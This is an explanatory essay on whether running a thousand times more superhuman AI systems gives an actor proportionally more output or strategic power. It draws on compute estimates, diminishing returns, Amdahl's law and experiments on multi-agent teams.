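# Many Superhuman AI Systems Against a Few: Strategic Value and the Diminishing Returns of AI Labour

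## What does it mean to compare many superhuman AI systems with a few?

A superhuman AI system is a computer program that does intellectual work better than human experts. Some programs have been superhuman in a single field for years, such as AlphaGo at the board game Go. A general system, which outperforms people at research, engineering, planning and most other mental work, would be more consequential. The companies and governments that had such systems would not all have the same number. One actor might have enough computers to run 1,000,000 at once, and a rival only enough for 1,000. The extra 999,000 might get far more done, or only a little more, and it is a separate question whether their owner could turn the difference into power over the rival. The figures are arbitrary, and most of the arguments depend on the ratio between them, a thousand to one.

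### Why AI labour comes in countable units

Training a current AI system is slow and expensive, but it only has to happen once. It produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, that determines how the model responds. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and run as many copies, or instances, as the available computers allow. By contrast, a firm that wants to double a team of forty engineers has to find forty more people, each of whom took decades to raise and educate, and no two of whom know the same things.

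*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists what follows from this. Operators can copy a system's memory along with its code, so a new instance starts with everything the original had learned. They can start, halt and resume instances and move them between machines. Near-identical instances can also pool their experience, including the raw signals that adjust their weights. An operator could turn one instance into a specialist in, say, turbine blades, run ten thousand copies for a week and then stop them all without losing anything.

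A count of AI systems is a more reliable measure than a head count of employees, because copies of one model are equally capable and each costs roughly the same to run. "AI labour" here means the useful work that AI systems do. The amount depends on how many systems are running, which is limited mostly by computing power, and on how fast and capable each one is.

### Number, speed and ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these dimensions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many general domains. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively smarter. *Superintelligence 5*,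 a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, compares these to the ways a baker might improve, by making more cakes, making a cake faster, or making better cakes.

Speed can usually substitute for numbers, but the reverse is often not true. A person working at ten times normal speed can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would, because the task is hard to divide. The fast person can also do ten people's jobs one after another without having to coordinate with anyone. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a comparable fast system can do anything a collective can do, at least as well. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could try different approaches in turn. The conclusion seems right for pure thinking but is less convincing for physical work,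 where a mind at ten times human speed still waits all night for a bacterial culture to grow, and where being in many places at once can help.

Ability is harder to increase with either. Corporations are the nearest thing to a collective superintelligence that exists, and *Are corporations superintelligent* gives a fair account of what they can and can't do. A large firm can engineer a whole phone or run thousands of coffee shops, because that work can be divided into tasks that one person can do. But ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity in Einstein's place. Nobody can rerun that history to check, so the example is an intuition and deserves limited weight.

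A similar distinction appears in recent economic models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology. Greater efficiency yields more AI research input from each unit of computing power, which amounts to having more workers. Greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Extra efficiency does not directly help with tasks that no AI can yet perform, and because the tasks in this model depend on one another, those tasks slow the research as a whole.

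### What counts as one system

Some definitions of superintelligence already allow a single system to include millions of instances. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as a median human and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that is superhuman across virtually all tasks of human interest. They note that a single ASI may be a collective of millions of instances acting in parallel. They set the bar for ASI very high to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. An ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It should also do so in a tenth of the time or less, which means matching well over a hundred thousand person-years of expert work within a year.

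By that standard, "a million superintelligences" is ambiguous. It could mean a million instances that together make one ASI, or a million ASIs with perhaps millions of instances each. In the running example, the unit is a single instance that is superhuman at its work. The example leaves open whether a thousand of them together would meet the DeepMind standard. If they would, both actors have an ASI, and one ASI is larger than the other.

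### Equal ability or equal budget

"Many against a few" can mean two comparisons. In the equal-ability comparison, both actors run the same model at the same speed, but one runs a thousand times as many copies. In the equal-budget comparison, both actors spend the same total on running their systems. If one runs a million systems and the other runs a thousand, each of the million costs a thousandth as much to run and is weaker.

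Suppose each independent attempt by the strong model has one chance in a thousand of solving a hard problem. A thousand attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A million attempts are almost certain to produce at least one. So when the two sides have equally able models, the larger side does better, but making a thousand times as many attempts raises its chance of success by only 37 percentage points.

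Now suppose the larger side runs a cheap model that cannot solve the problem. All million attempts fail, and the side with a thousand systems wins. If the job is instead to translate ten million routine documents, which the cheap model does just as well and just as quickly, the larger side wins on an equal budget, finishing about a thousand times sooner.

If the systems on both sides are equally capable, the larger side can always match the smaller by leaving 999,000 of its systems idle. The extra systems therefore cannot hurt it unless they cost too much to keep or get in each other's way, but how much they help is an open question. If the two sides instead have equal budgets, it is also unclear which side has the advantage.

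Arguments that fix neither ability nor budget tend to be inconclusive. Calcagni (2024), in *Can AI quantity beat AI quality*, imagined a contest in which N simple AIs each steal one coin per round with probability p, while a single advanced AI steals C coins with probability q. The simple AIs take Np coins on average and the advanced AI takes Cq, so the simple AIs come out ahead when N is larger than Cq/p. Calcagni found no clear winner, and admitted that the game leaves out the cost of running the agents. This omission matters because without that cost nothing limits N, and either side can be made to win by changing N.

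### Diminishing returns, and cooks without ovens

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. Here are invented figures for a bakery with two ovens:

| Cooks | Loaves per hour | Marginal product of the last cook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | 35 | 3 |
| 5 | 35 | 0 |

The second cook adds more than the first did, because two people can divide the work. From the third onward, each cook adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. Eventually, adding a worker can even lower total output. *No Free Lunch*, an economics textbook, gives the example of a sandwich line where workers share the same equipment and space until they get in each other's way.

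Diminishing returns depend on what stays fixed. An owner who adds ovens and floor space along with the cooks can avoid them, at least for bread. So it matters a great deal whether the actor with a million systems also has a thousand times as many laboratories as its rival, or only the same number. Even with more laboratories, though, making the same discovery a second time is worth little.

The side with more systems can have a large advantage even when returns diminish. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of systems only doubles output. Going from a thousand systems to a million takes three tenfold increases, so a side with a million produces eight times as much as a side with a thousand, even though the last system added contributes almost nothing.

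How soon extra cooks stop being useful depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input (here, cooks) can replace another (ovens). The elasticity is low if bread can only be made in an oven, and higher if spare cooks can make flatbread in pans. When it is below one, the number of ovens limits output, however many cooks there are. At one or above there is no such limit, though each new cook may still add less than the last. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) treats an elasticity of one half as strong mutual dependence between technology and human skill, and five as easy replacement.

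In AI research, AI systems supply labour, but several other inputs could limit progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labour, data, and computing power for experiments and for training, and treats the risk of a bottleneck as dependent on how complementary the inputs are. If the elasticity of substitution is well below one, and a thousand AI systems can already use all of the scarce input, then expanding to a million systems would add very little until the supply of that input increased.

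### Output, and output relative to a rival

Suppose the million systems produce eight times as much as the thousand. An actor that wants cures for diseases cares about the absolute amount produced and loses nothing from its rival's output. The ratio matters to an actor that is bidding against the rival or defending its networks against the rival's attacks. Systems that only broke the rival's machines would add nothing to absolute output but might considerably improve the actor's relative position.

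Scholars of international relations have long made this distinction for states. The Open University's *Absolute gains* illustrates it with growth figures for 2010, when the Chinese economy grew by 10.4% and the American by 3.0%. The American economy was larger than the year before, but its lead over China's had shrunk.

The same action can raise one of the two measures and lower the other. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an American government that blocks the sale of new AI-made technologies abroad. National output falls because American firms lose customers, but the country's share of future world output rises because other countries can no longer copy the technologies they would have bought. An arms race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms even as one gains power over the other.

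### Decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme relative advantage is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain such an advantage the "dominance doctrine".

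Being ahead is a much weaker condition. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that where several AI powers coexist, a developer that is months behind may lose only some market share. For a lead to become decisive through self-improvement, the leader's capabilities must double in much less time than the rival needs to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, a half-year lead gives the leader time to train one or two successors.

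Winning a particular contest does not amount to a decisive strategic advantage either. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the party that was stronger by any measure failed to impose the outcome it wanted. The early Cold War is a harder case. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that for some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Senior officers argued for a preventive war, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the death toll. Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage does not require a willingness to use it, so the United States may have had one in that sense. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses a stricter definition that requires "plausible political will", which the United States probably did not meet.

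An actor could also have the power to do enormous damage without being able to rule anyone. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed the term "major strategic advantage" for the ability to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means ten million deaths or more.

That leaves wealth. (The think tank RAND uses a separate term, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that economic feedback widens until a rival can no longer catch up.) In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, people discussed how much more productive a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become to outcompete the world. One commenter, diegocaleiro, thought that half of world output was too strict a test, since superiority over a well-chosen fraction, such as the armies of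 the northern hemisphere, might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a thousandfold increase (the same ratio as a million systems to a thousand) would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI was better suited to production than to war, so he expected governments to confiscate a dominant firm's assets sooner than the firm would get away with seizing theirs.

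## How many systems could be run at once, and what sets the number?

The number of AI systems that an owner can run at once is the computing capacity set aside for them, divided by the capacity that each one needs:

N = (H × f × u) / r

The number of systems that can run at once is Hfu/r, where H is the rated capacity of the owner's hardware, f is the fraction of it used to run systems, u is the fraction of the rated capacity that the hardware reaches in practice, and r is the capacity that one running system needs. These inputs are hard to estimate. A chip is limited in how much arithmetic it can do per second, how much data it can hold in memory, and how fast it can move data between memory and processor, and whichever limit is reached first sets the number of systems.

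### From chips to systems

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Tokens per second is therefore a convenient unit for both what the hardware can produce and what each system uses.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI, estimates the output of the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that all the chips run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second, about the slowest speed that feels acceptable. The first two columns of the table are Epoch's, and the other two come from dividing by 35.

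| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output of all the chips (tokens per second) | Systems at 35 tokens per second | Chips needed for a million systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 6,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 20,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 240,000 |

The number of systems that can run at once varies forty-fold with context, the amount of text each system has to process at once. The middle row is typical of AI agents that write software, and long coding sessions use much more context than the bottom row. The actor with a thousand systems needs few chips in any row, at most 240, which fill three or four of the 72-chip racks that Epoch assumes.

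Longer contexts need more memory and computation. Before writing anything, the model processes all the text it has received and stores the intermediate results in a cache, so that it does not have to reprocess the text for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache for 8,000 tokens takes about 280 megabytes. The weights take 500 gigabytes, but all the sessions on a rack can share one copy, whereas each needs its own cache. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. If memory were the only limit, it could hold about 46,000 sessions of 8,000 tokens, or 2,900 of 128,000. The chips also have to read a session's whole cache for each token they write, and the arithmetic for processing the input grows with the square of its length.

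*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes cases in which a machine serving a model has no memory left for more sessions, even though it is far below its limits on arithmetic and data movement. Agents make this shortage worse. Most of an agent's context at any step is text it has already processed, and caching that work avoids repeating it but uses memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that long conversations strain the fast memory and force operators to move caches into slower kinds. Epoch's calculation treats every request as new, so for a long-running agent it includes the computation needed to reread text that a good operator would have cached. The bottom row of the table is probably too low for that reason.

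The number also depends on utilisation, the u in the formula. When Epoch fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs, it found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated data-movement speed. Correcting for this cut a rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

Because many limits affect how many systems can run at once, measuring arithmetic capacity alone can mislead. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its raw arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

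### Many slow systems or a few fast ones

The owner of a rack can choose between more systems and faster ones, within limits. To write a token, the chips must read all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes a little under a millisecond. They can use the same read to write a token for every other session on the rack, so up to a point, adding sessions takes almost no extra time.

In Epoch's idealised version, before the corrections, one session alone on a rack would write about 1,150 tokens per second. With 870 sessions each would still write about 770, so the rack produces 580 times as much while each session slows by a third. Past that point the chips have no arithmetic to spare, and every further session takes its tokens from the others. With 8,700 sessions, each gets about 77 tokens per second and the total is the same as with 870. (At a context of 25,000 tokens the turning point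 comes much earlier, at about 130 sessions.)

An owner could therefore replace the 8,700 sessions with 870 that run ten times as fast, without losing any total output. With only 87 sessions, each would run about fourteen times as fast, not a hundred, and most of the rack's arithmetic capacity would go unused. Speed is usually more useful than a larger number of systems, but each kind of chip limits how fast a system can run, and hardware beyond what is needed to reach that limit can only add more systems. So an actor with a million systems cannot simply exchange them for a thousand that think a thousand times faster.

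In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, which they considered the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that, at the end of that year, a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 500 words per second, fifty times human thinking speed. The same output could instead supply fifty million copies thinking at human speed, if the memory could hold that many contexts. That output is roughly 670 million tokens per second, more than Epoch's estimate for all 3.4 million chips with long contexts. The forecast relies on specialised chips and large efficiency gains during 2027, so it is too early to say whether it was wrong.

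### Why the computers that trained a model can run so many copies

A developer that has just trained a model owns or rents the machines that trained it, and those machines can run a great many copies. Lukas Finnveden made this argument in 2023 using two rules of thumb. Training a model with W weights on D tokens takes about 6 × W × D arithmetic operations, and running it takes about 2 × W operations per token. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to produce about 3 × D tokens.

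The size of the model has dropped out. A larger model costs more to run, but it cost more to train in the same proportion. What matters is how much text the developer trained it on and how long that took. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 trillion tokens in 100 days. Over the next 100 days the same machines could produce 300 trillion tokens, or 35 million per second, which is a million copies at 35 tokens per second each. (Holden Karnofsky's 2022 figure of several hundred million copies, each running for a year, comes from similar reasoning.)

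Some of the assumptions are out of date. The argument counts only arithmetic, but today's models are often limited by memory and data movement. It also counts only the tokens that a model writes, and agents read far more than they write. If a copy has to process 25 new tokens for each one it produces, the million copies become about 38,000, though caching would recover much of that loss. Training used to be one pass through a body of text, but developers now also have models practise on tasks. This generates a lot of text during training, so D no longer measures the compute used in training very well.

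The number has also risen because a single training run no longer takes up a large part of a developer's machines. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that research and training together took only about half of its computing power in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. Finnveden's conclusion still holds, but a count based on a single training run would now leave out most of the machines a developer could use.

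### Agents and workers

The most recent worldwide estimate is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips can be produced. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) converts projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiplies that by the number of agents one such chip can run. Li and Bye count each session that runs without a break as one agent, and assume the kind of model that powers coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. The result, as reported in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time.

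With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the upper bound. For the equal-budget comparison, the two figures imply that an owner could run roughly 11 to 58 cheaper agents in place of one frontier agent.

The estimate is of how many agents the hardware could support. Actual numbers will be lower, because chips also need a data centre and electricity, and some will be used for training and experiments. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, which would reduce the number of frontier agents to between 7 and 34 million. The number of agents per chip is probably the least certain input, because developers of closed models do not publish the models' sizes.

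Even so, a million frontier agents would take only 0.6% to 3% of this hardware. Several companies and governments could run the larger number of systems in the running example, and almost any firm could run the smaller number.

A year earlier, in October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had the hardware to deploy 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It divided the tokens that OpenAI's models generated in a day, about 19 trillion, by the tokens that a person gets through in a working day. The second number is hard to estimate, and the 7 million combines two approaches. The first assumes that people think at perhaps 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. The second looks at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on such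 tasks, so matching a day's work took 800,000 to 8 million, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing capacity by a guess at that of the human brain, gives about 100,000.

The 7 million and 171 million figures do not show 24-fold growth, because the first covers one company's hardware in 2025 and the second covers the world's through 2027. They also use different units. An agent is a session that occupies part of a chip, whether or not it achieves anything, while a digital worker is an amount of work. An agent writing 35 tokens per second around the clock produces 3 million tokens a day, so it counts as nearly thirteen workers by the thinking-speed measure and between 0.4 and 4 by the software measure. Li and Bye instead convert by hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so their 33 to 171 million agents work as many hours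 as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. None of these conversions covers tasks that the model cannot do at all.

### Cheaper AI gives everyone more systems

The capacity needed to run a system of a given ability has been falling fast, and prices give some idea of how fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compared the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates since 2023. The price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. For example, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question.

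Prices fall 75-fold per year when a level of performance is new, but 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that sellers can charge a premium at first and then lose it to competition, in which case part of the early fall does not reflect greater efficiency. In the comments on their article, Nils H. Lehr noted that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be subsidising some of the low prices. Another commenter, Mira, expected the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark answer, since retries and human approval also cost money. The figure of 13 is therefore a rough guide to how many more copies an owner can run. Owners also spend part of any gain on running stronger models instead of more copies.

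Whatever the true rate, a fall in price that reaches everyone does not change the ratio of one side's systems to the other's. If both actors in the running example can run 13 times as many systems next year, they will have 13 million and 13,000, which is still 1,000 to 1. In the formula, r falls for both and cancels out. The ratio depends on each side's hardware, the share of it devoted to running these systems, and any efficiency that only one side has.

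If efficiency improves 13-fold per year, a developer that kept a year of gains to itself would run 13 times as many systems as a rival with the same chips. A thousandfold advantage from efficiency alone would take about 2.7 years of secret progress at that rate, or about 4.5 years at the slower rate of 4.7-fold per year. Nobody outside the developers can tell how large their private efficiency gains are, because the price data cover only what is on sale.

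### Who has the chips

Hardware is easier to count. In its chip users explorer, Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but the largest of these five leading developers had only about three times as much as the smallest.

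The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic may have had 15% to 20% between them. They have been growing faster than the rest. If they kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch offers this as an illustration and doubts the chip industry could keep up.

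The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But companies can rent machines abroad, so a chip's location does not determine who uses it.

Renting also makes companies' shares of computing power less stable. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If everything else stayed as it was in December 2025, that contract alone would take Anthropic from twice xAI's computing power to nearly five times. A cloud company or government that could cancel such contracts would have some control over how many systems each side runs.

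No leading developer has anywhere near a thousand times as much hardware as another. A thousandth of OpenAI's share is about 1,700 H100-equivalents, the scale of a company well outside the leading group. For one leading developer to run a thousand times as many systems as another, several smaller advantages would have to multiply. Suppose it has three times as many chips as its rival and uses half of them on a project, while the rival uses 6% of its own. It would then have about 25 times as many systems on the project. A year of private efficiency gains would raise that to about 325 times as many.

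Of these, an owner can change the share of chips given to the project fastest. But a developer that took half its chips for its own purposes would be turning away customers whose money pays for its next chips. Epoch's rough proxies for demand were growing about tenfold per year in early 2026, while the capacity to serve it was growing 3.4-fold. The project would also compete with the developer's researchers for the computing power that experiments need.

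## How much more does a team achieve when agents are added?

Adding agents to a job can improve the result or finish the job sooner, and giving them separate jobs gets more work done. A team can achieve one of these three gains without another, though people often confuse them. For example, a team whose result is no better than a single agent's may still finish much sooner, and a thousand agents that cannot speed up one job can still finish a thousand different jobs at once.

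### How much sooner a team can finish

Most jobs include steps that have to wait for other steps, such as testing a program that nobody has finished writing. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the limit that such steps put on a team's speed:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here N is the number of agents, p is the fraction of the work that they can do in parallel, and S is the speedup, or how many times faster they finish than one agent would. The formula applies to a job of fixed size and leaves out the time spent on co-ordination.

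Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and a team can share out 95 of those hours. A thousand agents finish the shared part in under six minutes, and a million finish it in a third of a second. Both teams still need five hours for the sequential part, so the extra 999,000 agents save less than six minutes. The extra agents make a large difference only if almost none of the work is sequential. If the sequential part of the 100 hours were just 36 seconds, the thousand would need about 6.6 minutes and the million about 36 seconds, which is about eleven times faster.

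*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had to complete twenty programming subtasks, such as the functions of a mathematics library. In the most parallel version eighteen subtasks were independent, and in the most sequential version sixteen depended on one another. Under the law, five agents can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one on the most parallel version, 1.7 times as fast on a mixed version and 1.2 times as fast on the most sequential.

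When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the speedups came out in that order. Even on the most parallel jobs, the typical speedup was only about 2.2, well below the law's limit. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit. On the sequential jobs, the teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast.

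These were small jobs with dependencies that the researchers had fixed beforehand. In real work, p depends partly on how the team goes about the job. Spare agents can start on several versions of a later step before anyone knows which will be needed, then discard the rest. This wastes most of their work, but an owner with a million systems may accept that.

### When agents give the same answer

A team can also do better than one agent by pooling its answers. If a thousand people estimate the weight of an ox, many of their errors cancel out, and the average is usually better than a typical guess. But if they all started from the same wrong figure in a newspaper, averaging would not correct it. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

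The effective team size is the number of independent workers that would supply as much information as the actual team:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of zero, every agent adds its full share of information. With any fixed positive correlation, the number of independent agents that a group is worth can't exceed one divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are worth 9.9 independent ones and a million are worth 10. At 0.001, a thousand are worth 500 and a million are worth 999, so having a thousand times as many agents doubles the information.

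The ceiling disappears if the correlation falls as the team grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) models the correlation as c × N^(−β), where N is the number of agents and β measures how quickly the correlation falls. If β is zero, the effective team size has a ceiling of 1/c. If β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of agents. If β is one or more, it grows in proportion to the number of agents.

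To find out which of these applies, they tested up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 724 hard multiple-choice questions, 1,017 numerical word problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, each agent received the other agents' answers before revising. In one control condition, it received only its own earlier answer, and in another, it received answers to unrelated questions.

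Thirty debating agents had an effective team size of about 1.2 on both sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on the word problems, so on all three they were equivalent to fewer than two independent agents. Without debate, the effective size on the word problems reached about 6 and was still growing. If that curve continued, a thousand agents would be equivalent to about 17 independent agents and a million to about 96, so a thousandfold increase in agents would raise the effective size less than sixfold. This extrapolates very far from thirty agents, but it uses the more favourable of the curves.

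Debate did not noticeably reduce the teams' accuracy. On the word problems, accuracy rose from 10% to between 26% and 28%, whether the agents read one another's answers or only reconsidered their own. Most of the gain that people attribute to debate therefore seems to come from reconsidering an answer, which an agent can do alone.

A low effective team size also doesn't necessarily mean that a team performs badly, because the main measure is the variety of its answers. Thirty agents that all give the correct answer count as one. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87% alone on the hard multiple-choice questions, and a debating team of five had an effective size of 1.02. The extra agents were redundant there but did no harm. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how far agents were right and wrong on the same questions, which is closer to what an owner cares about,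 and found a hard ceiling in every case.

Mixing different models raised the ceiling. Teams of equal parts Qwen, Llama and Ministral models had ceilings of about 1.9, 2.9 and 1.8 on the three sets of questions, compared with 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2 for Qwen alone. In the fitted curves β stays near zero, so the mixed teams still have a ceiling, although the paper's abstract calls the result an escape from the hard ceiling. An actor with a million copies of one model might still gain more independent judgement by acquiring a second model than by running another million copies of the first.

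Nearly all the models in the study were small, with 7 to 32 billion weights, so these numbers may not apply to superhuman systems. But greater ability did not obviously help. The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen had lower ceilings than the 7-billion-weight version on all three sets. A short question with one right answer is also close to the worst case for a team, because every agent has to do the whole job.

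### Teams that divide the work

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work in teams that divide the job. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same 120-billion-parameter model. They share files and a message board. During training, the whole team received a single reward for the result, and a time limit encouraged it to work in parallel.

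The table shows percentage scores on five of the tests: olympiad-level mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced), professional tasks (JobBench), searches for hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp-Internal), changes to existing software (SWE-Bench Pro) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1). In one of the last two columns, a single agent had to write as many tokens as the eight-hire team before it could submit. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model picked one of their answers.

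| Test | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, same tokens as eight hires | Pick of eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Hard searches | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Software changes | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
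| Command line | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Eight hires beat one agent on 12 of 16 tests, and the average gain over all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. The professional tasks are the only ones in this table where the score rose with each increase in team size. On proofs and searches, the first two hires supplied most or all of the gain. On software changes, two hires helped, but eight did worse than one agent.

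Much of the improvement came from writing more rather than from teamwork. The eight-hire teams wrote between four and eight times as many tokens as a single agent on most tests. A single agent made to write as much recovered about four fifths of the teams' gain on the tests where teams had done better. The eight separate agents came within a point of the team on average. They did best on hard searches, where one lucky attempt is enough and the right answer is easy to recognise, and much worse on professional tasks, which require combining separate pieces of work.

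The clearer gain was in time. A single agent writing the same number of tokens took about three times as long as the team, for example 132 minutes per proof instead of 48. The eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long, because the selector had to wait for the slowest of them and then read all eight attempts. (These times come from a calculation in which each agent writes 50 tokens per second, with the measured running time of its tools added. Real servers would add queues.)

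Under Amdahl's law, nine agents work three times as fast as one if about 75% of the work is parallel, and no number of agents can work more than four times as fast. This is a rough inference from an average over different tests, and it counts co-ordination as sequential work, but it suggests that a thousand agents might achieve little more than nine on jobs of this kind.

The larger teams did little better on longer jobs. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, the single agent led for roughly the first 24 minutes while the teams were still hiring and planning. Teams with two and four hires then overtook it and finished 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points ahead, respectively. The team with eight hires finished slightly behind the single agent. In a simulated betting season, the eight-hire team lost 23% of its money, compared with 4% for the single agent.

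Two models without this training, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse in a team than alone on 12 of the 16 tests. They may have been unfamiliar with the tools. If so, developers have to train models to work in a team, and an owner that only starts more copies may get little from them. Zarov and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues' comparison of 260 team set-ups, in which the gain from co-ordination shrank as the single agent became stronger. Superhuman systems would be stronger still, although their owners would presumably give them harder problems too.

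### When agents get in each other's way

Mieczkowski and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the agents had to choose their own subtasks. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organising team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time and erased each other's changes. They also rewrote work that teammates had already finished, or started functions that depended on others not yet written. The median number of failed software tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams sent more messages, and agents often spent whole rounds discussing who should do what without completing anything.

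When every agent in a team can talk to every other, the number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the team's size. Five agents make 10 pairs, a thousand make about half a million, and a million make about half a trillion. A central coordinator needs only one link to each agent, but the teams with fixed assignments had to wait longer for their slowest member, since no other agent could take over its work.

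Avalon's teams learned to avoid the worst of this. Co-ordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. This growth fitted a reporting tree much better than a network in which everyone talks to everyone. In a tree, the share of each agent's time spent on co-ordination levels off as the team grows, in this case not far above 30%. But larger trees have more layers, and the agent at the centre can still become overloaded. As training went on, the chief executives increasingly hired lead engineers who wrote the core of a program themselves, while the other specialists tested and reviewed it.

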